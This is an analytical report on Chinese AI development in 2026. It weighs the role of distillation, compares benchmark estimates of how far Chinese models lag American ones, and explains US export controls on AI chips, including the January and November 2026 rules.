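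The totals probably overstate the usable data. When a programmer uses an AI agent, the software often sends the same files and conversation again with each request, so many of the tokens may have come from the customer. Developers also discard poor answers, and no single company had all the exchanges. DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges would contain 1.5 billion tokens at 10,000 tokens each. It used more than five times as many samples to train its small models on R1's output.

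### How much of Chinese progress distillation could explain

Dmitri Alperovitch, a co-founder of the security company CrowdStrike, called distillation "part of the reason for the rapid progress of Chinese AI models", according to Just Security. The same article cites the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, as suggesting that distillation may partly explain how Chinese developers come close to American performance with far less compute. Both statements are weaker than the American agencies' description of distillation as the "critical core" of Chinese development.

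The argument about compute is plausible, but a company that distils still needs chips for pretraining and for reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from its own attempts.

Others consider distillation secondary, mainly because they think the large gains come from reinforcement learning. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026), by a researcher at the AI company Zyphra, makes this case, arguing that another model's answers mostly give training a head start before that stage. Zyphra also distils models, so the author has practical experience as well as an interest in defending the practice. DeepSeek's results support the argument, since reinforcement learning alone raised R1-Zero's AIME mathematics score from 15.6% to 77.9%, close to the finished R1's 79.8%.

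DeepSeek found many answers by OpenAI models among the web pages in its pretraining data, so the experiment wasn't entirely free of American influence. It therefore repeated the test on a small mathematics model that Alibaba had released before OpenAI's first reasoning model. Reinforcement learning brought this model to 22.3% on AIME, against 7.9% for Alibaba's own instruction-tuned version. This shows that reasoning can improve without a reasoning model to copy, but not that reinforcement learning would have improved R1 as much without the OpenAI text.

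Nathan Lambert, who worked on Olmo 3 and wrote the Interconnects article, thinks distillation contributes less than it used to. In *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*, he argued that reinforcement learning now accounts for more of a model's final performance, and noted that the strongest model is often not the best teacher. He thinks distillation helps most when a developer enters a field where it has little training material, such as advanced physics problems. This could help a Chinese model catch up quickly on one benchmark without closing the gap elsewhere.

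The White House said in an April 2026 memorandum that models made by unauthorised distillation "do not replicate the full performance of the original". Lebovic (2026) replied in *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled* that this was no longer consistently true, citing the cybersecurity abilities of the Chinese model GLM 5.1. If he is right, distillation doesn't limit a student model to its teacher's level, but it also can't explain the part of the student's ability that exceeds the teacher's.

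Companies probably differ in how much they depend on distillation. Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* argues that independent developers need other companies' answers more than technology giants do, because the giants can train on data from their own services. Anthropic's accusation against Alibaba suggests that the giants distil too. A company that lost access to other companies' models could pay Chinese experts to write examples, as American developers already pay American experts, but this would be slower and more expensive. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* discusses how developers with little compute can also keep up by replicating other companies' innovations, which does not require answers from those companies' models.

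Distillation could therefore explain much of a sudden improvement in one skill, especially if the developer has a strong base model and few examples of its own. In DeepSeek's experiment, the distilled model scored 3 to 26 points higher than the one trained with reinforcement learning alone, depending on the test. Distillation cannot explain the base model, and it probably explains less than half of a leading Chinese developer's overall progress, though no experiment has measured that share. Anthropic could narrow the uncertainty by training an open-weight Chinese base model with and without the 16 million exchanges it has, and publishing the difference.

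## Benchmark measurements of how far Chinese models lag

Researchers have often measured how far Chinese developers lag behind American ones, though no experiment has established how much Chinese developers gain from distillation. To measure the lag, researchers give American and Chinese models the same benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a score, and find when an American model first scored as high as the Chinese model does now. Estimates published in 2026 range from about six weeks to ten months. The popular figure of six months falls within that range, but people who quote it don't always mean the same thing by it.

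### Who says six months

DeepSeek has put its own lag at three to six months. Kai-Fu Lee, an investor in Chinese AI who once ran Google's business in China, has said six months. Both concede that China is behind, but their estimates are also good advertising, since many customers would accept a model six months behind if it costs much less.

AI leaders and policymakers in the United States took comfort in estimates that China was six to twelve months behind, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). Representative Harrigan used the same range as a warning, arguing that China may be content to follow at a fraction of the cost. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), treats the lag as time to prepare. The institute, which tests models for dangerous abilities, wants to know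 how long banks, hospitals and other targets have before anyone can download a model that attacks computers as well as today's best closed models.

### Two meanings of "behind"

The usual lag looks backward, to when the leaders were where the follower is now. A forward-looking lag is the time the follower still needs to reach the leaders' present level. If A(t) is the best American score at time t and C(t) is the best Chinese one, then:

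backward lag = t − s, where s is the first date on which A(s) ≥ C(t)

forward lag = u − t, where u is the first date on which C(u) ≥ A(t)

The two are equal if the follower repeats the leader's path after a constant delay, but they diverge if the leader speeds up and the follower doesn't. Suppose the leader is six points ahead and both gain one point a month, and then the leader starts to gain two points a month.

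| Months since the leader sped up | Leader's score | Follower's score | Backward lag | Forward lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 94 | 6 months | 6 months |
| 6 | 112 | 100 | 6 months | 12 months |
| 12 | 124 | 106 | 9 months | 18 months |

After half a year the backward lag is still six months, although the follower now needs twice as long to catch up.

In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the blogger scaling01 (2026) estimated in two ways how far Kimi K3, which Moonshot announced on 16 July 2026, lagged behind US models. On an index that combines many benchmarks, K3 scored between two OpenAI models that were 4.4 and 5.3 months older. But Anthropic had launched a considerably stronger model, Mythos Preview, on 7 April. If Chinese scores kept rising at their previous rate, they would match Mythos Preview's on 7 March 2027, eleven months after its launch and nearly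 eight months after K3's announcement. If Moonshot's scores continued on their own trend, they would do so on 23 December 2026.

The forward figures are much less certain because they depend on past rates of progress continuing. scaling01 also had to estimate Mythos Preview's score from results Anthropic had published on its own version of the index. Because of this uncertainty, most published lags are backward-looking, as are those below unless noted.

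### Epoch AI's index and other long series

The index that scaling01 used comes from the research institute Epoch AI. It relies on item response theory, a statistical method for comparing students who answered different exam questions. The method estimates each model's capability, c, and two properties of each benchmark, its difficulty, d, and its slope, a:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(c − d)))

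A model scores 50% on a benchmark when the model's capability equals the benchmark's difficulty. A benchmark's slope determines how sharply scores rise with capability, so a steeper slope better separates models of similar capability. Epoch can therefore place models on one scale even if they were not all tested on the same benchmarks.

Epoch AI found that every model at the frontier of this index since 2023 has been American, and that Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with lags ranging from four to fourteen months. The newest models in the data date from December 2025, before Kimi K3, so the average isn't good evidence about the lag at the end of 2026.

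Epoch AI calculated that open-weight models have lagged by an average of four months, or eight points on the index, since January 2026. Epoch compared this gap to the one between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart, so the same number of points can correspond to quite different amounts of time.

Scores on the index also change as Epoch AI revises it. Epoch earlier estimated that open-weight models lagged by three months and seven points, which it compared to the gap between OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5. In its later data, those two models are only about three points apart.

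The uncertainty in a single model's score can be larger than the lag. Epoch gave Kimi K2.6, which Moonshot released on 20 April 2026, a score of 151.6, with an interval from 148.4 to 159.3. The lower end is below the score of GPT-5, released in August 2025, and the upper end is above that of GPT-5.5, released three days after K2.6. The uncertainty about the lag is probably smaller than this interval suggests, because an error in a benchmark's estimated difficulty shifts many models' scores in the same direction.

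Mozilla, the organisation behind the Firefox browser, used a different yardstick. The evaluator METR estimates how long a task can be, measured by the time it takes a person, before a model completes it only half the time. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reports that the best closed models could handle tasks 1.74 times as long as the best open ones could, and that the closed models' task length doubled every 5.5 months. Those figures give the lag:

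5.5 months × log₂(1.74) ≈ 4.4 months

If the length doubled every four months instead, as scaling01 estimates it recently has in software engineering, the same difference in ability would be a lag of only 3.2 months. The faster the leaders improve, the shorter the lag for a given difference in ability.

Long-term measurements can differ even on when Chinese models lagged least. In *How far behind is open-source AI?*, yaroslavvb used the index of the testing firm Artificial Analysis and found the widest open-weight lag, 9.8 months, for DeepSeek V3 in December 2024. *How far behind are open models?*, which combines 17 benchmarks, found the smallest lag around DeepSeek R1 in January 2025. DeepSeek built R1 by training V3 to reason, and released it within a month of V3. The choice of benchmarks, and of models released within the same few weeks, can evidently determine whether the lag appears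 unusually small or large.

### Tests by the American and British governments

The most influential estimate of a long lag comes from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing centre in the US Commerce Department. CAISI (2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, released on 24 April 2026, and found it about eight months behind the American frontier.

CAISI used nine benchmarks in five domains: cyber, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics. It chose the benchmarks before seeing the results and weighted the domains equally. It ran the model on servers it rented, using DeepSeek's recommended settings, and checked the setup by reproducing one of the company's published scores. Its statistical method is similar to Epoch's but simpler, because it gives each task a difficulty but no separate slope.

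On CAISI's scale, a 400-point increase means ten times the odds of solving a task. V4 Pro scored 800, and GPT-5.5, released the day before it, scored 1,260. This 460-point gap means about 14 times the odds, so GPT-5.5 should solve about 93% of tasks that V4 Pro solves half the time. V4 Pro's score was closest to that of GPT-5, which was then about eight months old.

Two months later CAISI tested GLM-5.2, a model from the Beijing company Z.ai. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) found the model's overall ability similar to that of GPT-5.2, which was six months older. On cyber tasks it matched Anthropic's Opus 4.6, which was only four months older. The table gives selected scores from both evaluations, in per cent.

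| Benchmark | Questions | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GLM-5.2 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OTIS-AIME 2025 (school mathematics contest) | Public | 97 | 99 | 100 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | Public | 90 | 91 | 96 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing software bugs) | Public | 74 | 75 | 81 |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking puzzles) | Public | 32 | 39 | 71 |
| PortBench (rewriting programs in another language) | Private | 44 | 42 | 78 |
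| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract puzzles) | Mostly private | 46 | not given | 79 |

The three models scored almost the same on the mathematics contest. On PortBench, an unpublished benchmark built by CAISI, GPT-5.5 scored nearly twice as high as either Chinese model. GLM-5.2 did no better on it than V4 Pro, although CAISI's estimate of the overall lag had shrunk from eight months to six.

UK AISI tested only cyber skills. It chose 70 of its shorter tasks, which cover separate abilities such as finding a flaw in a program or breaking an encryption scheme, and gave each model five attempts at each. The tasks ranged from ones for technically trained beginners to ones that normally require ten years of experience. GLM-5.2 performed about as well at every level of difficulty as models released four months before it.

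The institute also runs cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that a model has to attack from start to finish. One of them, The Last Ones, has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far on it as Opus 4.5, a model almost seven months older. UK AISI used both kinds of test to estimate a lag of four to seven months, compared with the six to ten months it had measured for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. It trusts the ranges less because it has few of them and can't tell whether a model stalls for lack of hacking skill or because it loses track of a long plan.

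UK AISI did not try to get the best possible performance out of the open-weight models, so the true lag may be slightly shorter. It also warned that the figure was not a prediction of whether open-weight models would soon match the large advances in hacking that came with Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 in April.

The UK and US governments jointly published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) a week after Moonshot announced the model. On The Last Ones, K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. K3 completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts, while the two strongest closed models completed it six and seven times.

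The institutes also used ExploitBench, a public test in which a model receives a known flaw in V8, the software that runs web programs inside the Chrome browser, and has to build an attack from it. Shen (2026) reported in *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* that K3 scored 32.2%, while the top American models, which the institutes did not name, averaged 76.2%. The most serious result is arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker run any program on the victim's machine. K3 achieved this for none of the 41 flaws, while the best American models averaged 20.

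The institutes did not convert these results into a lag in months, but an earlier CAISI measurement gives a lower limit. Mythos Preview, which Anthropic launched 100 days before K3, scored 57% on the same benchmark, so K3 was more than three months behind in developing exploits. The testers had switched off the American models' outer safeguards, so they compared K3 with versions that ordinary customers cannot use. That is the right comparison for measuring what American developers can build, but it exaggerates the difference in what a customer gets.

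### Stanford's 2.7%

Stanford University's AI Index, an annual survey of the field, put the best American model only 2.7% ahead of the best Chinese one. The figure comes from Arena, a website where people compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. Arena turns the votes into ratings like those of chess players, and the two models were 39 points apart. In such a system, the expected share of votes for the higher-rated model is:

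1 / (1 + 10^(−39/400)) ≈ 0.56

Voters would therefore prefer the American model's answer in about 56 of 100 comparisons, a small but real advantage. Expressing the difference as a percentage of the rating is not useful, because the rating scale's zero point is arbitrary. A difference of 39 points is 2.7% of a rating of about 1,450. If Arena added 1,000 points to every model's rating, that percentage would fall to 1.6%, and people would vote exactly as before.

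Converting the 39-point gap into a lag in months requires knowing how fast the leaders' ratings had been rising. At ten points a month, the lag would be about four months, and at five points a month, nearly eight. Stanford's figure is therefore consistent with the claimed six-month lag, but also with shorter and longer ones.

Arena also measures what people like, and its voters may overrate fluent, confident answers that they can't check, as the crowd workers who judged ChatGPT's imitators did. A model can do much better on Arena than on other tests. In July, Kimi K3 beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in Arena's test of web page design, Axios reported. A week later, the British and American governments found Kimi K3 far behind in hacking.

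### Estimates from autumn 2026

After Kimi K3, Chinese developers released no new flagship models for more than two months, while OpenAI, Anthropic and Google released several. The commentator 佘 (2026) wrote in *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？* that some Chinese observers began to wonder whether their country's models were finished. Moonshot ended the lull on 23 October by releasing Kimi K3.1 Pro, a further-trained version of K3.

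Artificial Analysis gave Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro 55 points on its Intelligence Index, which combines ten tests, mostly of office work, coding and knowledge. In *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, the firm ranks it fourth among comparable models. Franzen (2026) noted in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* that it had overtaken OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Artificial Analysis expected the gap between the best open-weight model and the best closed model to shrink from 12 points to 3 once Moonshot published the weights. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests AI agents on programming work, K3.1 Pro scored 65.7 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 scored 66.4.

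By early December the gap on the Intelligence Index was back to 11 or 12 points, according to EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026). It widened because American companies had released stronger models in November. Those releases increased the gap in points immediately, but the backward lag still grew by only one day per day.

The machine-learning author Sebastian Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, calculated that lag on 3 December using the Progress Index, another Artificial Analysis product, which is meant for comparisons over time. For each open-weight model, he measured the time between the first publicly available closed model with at least the same score and the publication of the open model's weights. K3.1 Pro scored 337, a level that Claude Fable 5.1 had reached on 1 September. The lag was 64 days when Moonshot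 published the weights on 4 November, and 93 days by the time he wrote.

EconoTimes reported that Kimi reached the American level "within 93 days", but that number includes 29 days after the weights came out. Customers could already use the model through Moonshot on 23 October, 52 days after Fable 5.1. Raschka's method also tends to give short lags because American scores rise in jumps, so a closed model that exceeds the Chinese score may do so by a wide margin. On the same index, Kimi K3 was 95 days behind when its weights came out, so Moonshot gained about a month on the American frontier between the two releases.

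The best closed model on 3 December, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368, 31 points more than K3.1 Pro. Raschka's figure of 93 days does not include the time Moonshot will need to gain those points.

Scaling01's forecasts of this lag, 8.6 months based on Moonshot's own trend and eleven months based on all Chinese models, now look too long. Fable 5, released in June, was about as capable as Mythos Preview on Epoch's index, and K3.1 Pro passed Fable 5's score on the Progress Index by early November, seven months after Mythos Preview. The comparison mixes two indexes, so it casts doubt on the forecasts but doesn't refute them.

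UK AISI then tested K3.1 Pro on three new cyber ranges with stronger defences. UK AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), published on 8 December, reports that the model did about as well as Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic released in June. Neither model finished the hardest range. The result implies a lag of about four months from Mythos 5's release to Kimi's launch, or five to the release of Kimi's weights. UK AISI concluded that the gap had "broadly held" since July. Open-weight models had nonetheless caught up with the large advances of April, something UK AISI had declined to predict in the summer.

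Alibaba launched Qwen4-Max in mid-November and claimed that it rivals Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, Bloomberg reported. Comparisons like Raschka's don't cover the model because Alibaba kept its weights private, and Alibaba's claim can't be used to estimate a lag in months.

### Why the estimates disagree

Several evaluators measured DeepSeek V4 Pro against the same American competitors within a few months. Their estimates of its lag range from two to eight months.

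| Yardstick | American model at a similar level | Lag at release |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmarks that DeepSeek selected and reported | Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 | About 2 months |
| Artificial Analysis index, as plotted by yaroslavvb | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.2 months |
| UK AISI's short cyber tasks | Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| UK AISI's range The Last Ones | Below Claude Sonnet 4.5 | More than 7 months |
| CAISI's five domains | GPT-5 | About 8 months |

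DeepSeek's stated lag of three to six months is more modest than the two months that CAISI derived from the company's own scores.

Much of the variation in the estimated lag comes from differences in the tasks tested. Moonshot published 35 benchmark results for Kimi K3, of which 24 tested vision or work as an agent. scaling01 pointed out that none covered hacking, biology, chemistry or very long documents. K3 beat Opus 4.8 on 30 of the 35 and Fable 5 on 12. It matched Fable 5 at writing efficient code for AI chips but trailed a seven-month-old OpenAI model on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. K3 was about a month and a half behind on the Artificial Analysis index, which gives 58% of its weight to agent tasks and short programming tasks. That is less than a third of its lag on Epoch's index.

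Easy tests also hide differences between models. GPT-5.5 solved every problem in the OTIS-AIME contest, so even a much better model could not have scored higher. V4 Pro's 97% shows that it is good at school mathematics, but gives almost no indication of how far ahead GPT-5.5 is. SemiAnalysis therefore divided the history of open models into eras and measured each with the benchmarks that mattered at the time.

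The measured lag also depends on whether a benchmark's questions are public. A developer can train a model on published questions, either deliberately or because they appeared in the web pages it collected. It can also train on similar problems until the model's score rises more than its general ability. *How far behind are open models?* compares eight private benchmarks with nine public ones and finds open models 8–10 months behind on the private ones and 4–6 months behind on the public ones. This difference of about four months is the best available estimate of how much public benchmarks understate how far open-weight models lag.

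But Chinese models also did badly on ExploitBench and CTF-Archive-Diamond, which are public, so secrecy is not the whole explanation. Private tests often involve longer or less familiar work than school contests do, and part of the four months may come from that difference. Small choices in the setup also affect scores. When CAISI tested GLM-5.2 on mathematics, it used a prompt that Z.ai recommends, and scores were 5–10% lower without it.

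The evaluators have their own interests. DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai want customers and choose which results they publish. Z.ai ranked GLM-5.2 between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 at coding, while CAISI found it significantly worse than the older Opus 4.6 on PortBench. Outsiders cannot check the PortBench result because the benchmark is private. Mozilla campaigns for open-source software. CAISI belongs to the same department as BIS, which writes the export controls. It is unclear which result that department would prefer, because officials can cite a long lag as proof that the controls work or a short one as a reason to tighten them. CAISI committed to its benchmarks before testing, which is a good safeguard, and private benchmarks from other organisations broadly support its findings.

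Several of these figures measure the lag of open-weight models, which is only an indirect measure of China's lag. In December 2026 this is not a problem, because the leading open-weight model is Chinese. Raschka found the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, about three months further behind. In July 2024 the leading open-weight model was Meta's Llama 3.1, which was 71 days behind the closed frontier, and treating that as China's lag would have made Chinese developers look much closer than they were. Open-weight figures can also overstate China's lag, since a Chinese company may keep its best model closed, as Alibaba did with Qwen4-Max.

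Release dates are an imperfect record of when a company reached a given level of capability. Anthropic's staff could use a version of Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, six weeks before its launch. Counting from that day would add six weeks to the lag of any Chinese model that later matched it. Scaling01 suspects that more thorough safety testing delays American releases by about a month relative to Chinese ones. Chinese developers have unreleased models too, and Moonshot must have had K3.1 Pro in some form before October. The published lags compare only release dates, so the actual lag between the laboratories could be longer or shorter.

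### The range that fits the evidence

For 2026 as a whole, the evidence supports a backward lag of three to eight months. The shortest estimates, one and a half to two months, come from benchmarks that developers chose or from indexes dominated by the kind of work Chinese developers train for most. They are accurate for that work, so a company that wants a model to build web pages or write everyday software loses little by using the best Chinese one. The estimates of eight to ten months come from private tests of models released before Kimi K3 and are the best guide to how those models handled unfamiliar problems.

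Most broad measurements from the second half of the year show a lag of three to six months. Kimi K3 was 4.4 to 5.3 months behind on Epoch's index, and K3.1 Pro was four to five months behind on the British cyber ranges and three months behind on the Progress Index in December. The estimate of "about six months" fit the best Chinese models well in the spring and early summer. By December it was somewhat too high for Kimi K3.1 Pro on public tests, though it may still have been right for private ones.

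The lag has probably shrunk since 2025. UK AISI's estimate fell from 6–10 months to 4–7 months, and CAISI's fell from eight months to six between April and June. Both changes are small compared with the spread between benchmarks, and UK AISI's estimate did not fall further in the autumn.

The forward-looking lag is harder to estimate. Scaling01's forecasts of 8.6 to 11 months were probably too long, and Moonshot took about seven months to roughly match Mythos Preview. Policymakers should plan for an American advantage to last something like six to nine months, or less if Chinese developers keep gaining a month with each release.

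## What US export rules forbid and permit

The Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which BIS writes and enforces, are Washington's main legal tool for preserving its advantage. In 2026, BIS relaxed them for some chip sales to China and tightened them for Chinese companies that use chips outside China. For eighteen days in June, the Commerce Department also applied them to two of Anthropic's models.

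### How a control works

US export rules cover the sale of Nvidia's H200 chips to a cloud company in Shanghai, even though Nvidia designs the chip in California and TSMC makes it in Taiwan. BIS has authority over goods made in the United States or shipped from it. The foreign direct product rule extends that authority to items made abroad with certain American technology or software, or in a factory whose essential equipment came from such technology. Every leading-edge chip factory uses American machines, so practically every advanced AI chip falls under US rules, even if it never passes through the United States.

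The version of this rule for AI chips used to cover only chips going to certain destinations. In January 2025 BIS extended it to chips going anywhere, as Covington's *U.S. Department of Commerce Establishes Export Control Framework* (2025) explains.

Nvidia then has to classify the chip on the Commerce Control List. The most powerful AI chips have the number 3A090, and computers that contain them have 4A090. Whether Nvidia needs a licence depends on this number and the destination. The strictest requirements apply to Macau and to Country Group D:5, a list of countries under a US arms embargo, including China, Russia, Iran and North Korea.

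The buyer and the purpose matter too. If the Shanghai company were on the Entity List, Nvidia would probably need a licence to send it even ordinary goods that aren't on the control list. A sale for military intelligence use can require a licence even if selling the same goods to a supermarket would not.

BIS decides each licence application under a published review policy. Under a presumption of denial, it refuses unless the applicant gives it a strong reason to approve. Under case-by-case review, it considers the particular buyer and use without presuming denial. A change in review policy can therefore open or close a market even if the licence requirement stays the same.

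BIS can also impose a licence requirement on one company immediately, without publishing a rule, by sending it an is-informed letter. In April 2025 it used such a letter to stop Nvidia's sales of the H20, a chip made for the Chinese market.

### How BIS measures a chip

Most of the chip rules depend on total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is how many trillion multiply-and-add operations the chip can perform each second. The formula doubles it because each multiply-and-add is two operations. Chip makers usually count both in their advertised figure, so that figure only has to be multiplied by the number of bits in each operation.

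Nvidia advertises 3,958 trillion 8-bit operations per second for its H100. This assumes sparsity, a shortcut in which the chip skips some numbers that are zero. BIS counts operations without the shortcut, which halves the figure:

1,979 × 8 = 15,832 TPP

At 16 bits the H100 performs half as many operations, so its TPP comes out the same. The H200 has the same processor with larger and faster memory, so its TPP is also 15,832. The B200, from Nvidia's newer Blackwell generation, performs about 4,500 trillion 8-bit operations per second:

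4,500 × 8 = 36,000 TPP

The White House used a similar figure for the H100's class of chip in 2025. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*, it equated 26.9 million TPP with about 1,700 advanced chips, which works out at 15,824 TPP each.

TPP is a theoretical maximum and doesn't account for how quickly a chip can fetch data from memory. Memory speed often limits a chip running a finished model, because the chip has to read the model's weights again for each new token. A chip with a low TPP can therefore be much better at running models than at training them.

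### The chip rules from 2022 to 2025

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued the first broad controls on AI chips on 7 October 2022. According to a BIS summary a year later, they covered advanced chips, computers containing them and some chipmaking equipment. They also restricted how American citizens and residents could help Chinese factories make advanced chips.

A chip needed a licence for export to China if it scored at least 4,800 on the measure now called total processing performance (TPP) and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. Nvidia's A100 met both conditions, with a TPP of 4,992 and a transfer rate of 600 gigabytes per second. Nvidia reduced the transfer rate and sold the modified chip to China as the A800. It did the same with the H100, which it sold there as the H800.

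In October 2023 BIS dropped the connection-speed test, so both these chips now needed a licence. It added a measure of performance density, which is TPP divided by the chip's area, to stop companies getting round the limit by combining smaller chips. It also extended the licence requirement to dozens of other countries and to companies with headquarters in China, wherever they were.

Nvidia then designed the H20. Its TPP is 2,368, just below one of the new limits of 2,400, but its memory is faster than the H100's. This made the H20 weak at training models but good at running them, and Nvidia could sell it without a licence until the letter of April 2025.

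Selling China fewer chips does little if Chinese factories can make equally good ones, so the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) also restricted what those factories need. Its *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (December 2024) added controls on two dozen types of chipmaking equipment and on high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips that sit beside the processor and supply it with data. Two new foreign direct product rules extended the controls to equipment that companies in other countries make with American technology.

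The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, was the Biden administration's last and most ambitious attempt to control AI exports. It would have required a licence to export advanced chips almost anywhere. Close allies would have received broad exemptions, China and other embargoed countries would have stayed under the strictest policy, and the countries in between would have faced limits on how much computing power they could import. A small buyer in the middle group could have ordered chips with up to 26.9 million TPP (total processing performance) without a licence.

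A companion rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), required chip manufacturers such as TSMC to presume that any advanced processor they made for someone else was a restricted AI chip, unless they could show otherwise in one of several ways. Without this presumption, a Chinese designer could order an AI chip and describe it as something less sensitive.

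In May 2025, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the Diffusion Rule, days before companies had to comply with most of it. But the rule had also rewritten earlier controls, and the administration took eighteen months to remove it formally, so companies had to guess which of the older requirements still applied. The administration also reversed itself on Nvidia's H20 chip, agreeing in July 2025 to let the company sell it to China again. The next month, Nvidia agreed to give the government 15% of the revenue.

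### What China may buy since January 2026

The H200 is a much larger concession than the H20 because it has more than six times the TPP. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), in force since 15 January, replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips with less than 21,000 TPP and less than 6,500 gigabytes per second of memory bandwidth. Nvidia still needs a licence for every sale.

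| Chip | TPP | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) | January 2026 limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | 15,832 | 3,350 | Below both |
| Nvidia H200 | 15,832 | 4,800 | Below both |
| AMD MI325X | 20,920 | 6,000 | Below both |
| Nvidia B200 | 36,000 | about 8,000 | Above both |

AMD's MI325X is only 80 TPP below the limit. BIS names it and the H200 as examples, so BIS evidently set the limits to fit existing products. The new policy also covers only chips that were already on sale in the United States when BIS published the rule, so Nvidia can't design a new chip to fit just inside the limits, as it did with the A800 and the H20.

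An applicant must certify that sales to China won't delay American customers' orders for its advanced chips or take up factory capacity needed for those customers. The total shipped to China and Macau may not exceed half of what American customers have received of the same chip since its launch. For example, if American customers had received 600,000 H200s by the time of an application, the limit would be 300,000.

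A US laboratory independent of the buyer and seller has to check each shipment's specifications before it leaves. The laboratory can test a sample that it selects itself, so most of the chips will probably go to China untested. This check can detect a chip that is more powerful than the licence allows, but not how the buyer later uses the chips.

The buyer must promise that the chips will not go to the Chinese military or intelligence services and that it will screen customers who use them over a network. The exporter must also give the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) a list of remote users from China and seven other places, including Russia and Iran. BIS has to rely largely on information from the buyer.

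One condition applies to buyers that rent out their computing power. Neither they nor their customers may transfer weights trained on the chips to anyone not named in the licence application, unless BIS agrees. Read literally, this would stop a developer like Moonshot from publishing an open-weight model it trained on H200s rented from a Chinese cloud company. BIS did not discuss open-weight models in the rule, so it may not have intended this.

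The 25% charge is separate from the rule. President Trump announced in December 2025 that the government would take a quarter of the proceeds from H200 sales to China, and it collects the money through a tariff on such chips when they enter the United States. TSMC makes the chips in Taiwan, but they must enter the United States for testing before they can go to China. The administration probably chose an import tariff because the US Constitution forbids taxes on exports.

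Only exports from the United States to users in China and Macau qualify for the easier review. An H200 sent to China from a warehouse in Singapore still faces a presumption of denial. So does an H200 for a Chinese company's data centre in Malaysia, although BIS might approve the same chip for that company's data centre in Shanghai.

### Chinese subsidiaries abroad

For a year, it was unclear whether BIS would enforce the licence requirement for sales to Chinese companies outside China. A 2023 rule had introduced the requirement, but the Diffusion Rule merged it into a worldwide one. When the administration stopped enforcing the Diffusion Rule, some sellers could conclude that sales to a Chinese subsidiary in Malaysia no longer needed a licence.

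In May 2026 the Commerce Department announced in guidance that it would enforce the requirement. NTD's *US Takes Step to Halt Nvidia AI Chip Shipments to Chinese Firms* noted that nobody knew how many chips had gone to such companies in the meantime. The guidance did not require data centres to switch off the chips they already had, or suppliers to stop servicing them. Chinese companies could also still take the simpler option of renting chips owned by others.

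### The remote-access rule of November 2026

BIS issued an opinion in January 2009 that renting out computing power is not an export, and confirmed it in 2014, according to Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) restricted large rentals of advanced chips to Chinese companies in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). BIS released this interim final rule on 16 November, and it took effect on 19 November. BIS will accept public comments until 19 January 2027 and can still revise the rule after reading them. The text refers to AI as "Super Intelligence" or "SI" because Trump ordered the name change.

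BIS made suppliers apply for a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre if they know the centre will provide a "significant" amount of computing power to companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in China or another D:5 country. Under the EAR, knowledge includes being aware that something is very likely, so a supplier can't avoid the requirement by not asking. BIS reviews the applications case by case. It did not redefine renting out computing power as an export.

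"Significant" means more than 12 million TPP. For the H100 or H200:

12,000,000 / 15,832 = 757.96

A data centre can therefore provide up to 757 H200s or 333 B200s without crossing the threshold. These chips usually come in servers of eight, so the limit is 94 full servers of H200s or 41 of B200s.

That is small for frontier training, but still useful. DeepSeek reported using about 2.79 million chip-hours for the final training of its V3 model in 2024, on H800s, which have the same TPP as an H100. The same work would take about five months on 757 H200s. A developer with only that much computing power could not run many experiments at the same time.

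Renting 700 chips in each of several places may not avoid the limit. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the limit also covers "linked data centers", which share resources, balance work and copy data as if they were one. Separate sites would stay below the limit only if they operated separately. Each could use a finished model to answer customers' questions, but training one large model across them would be hard.

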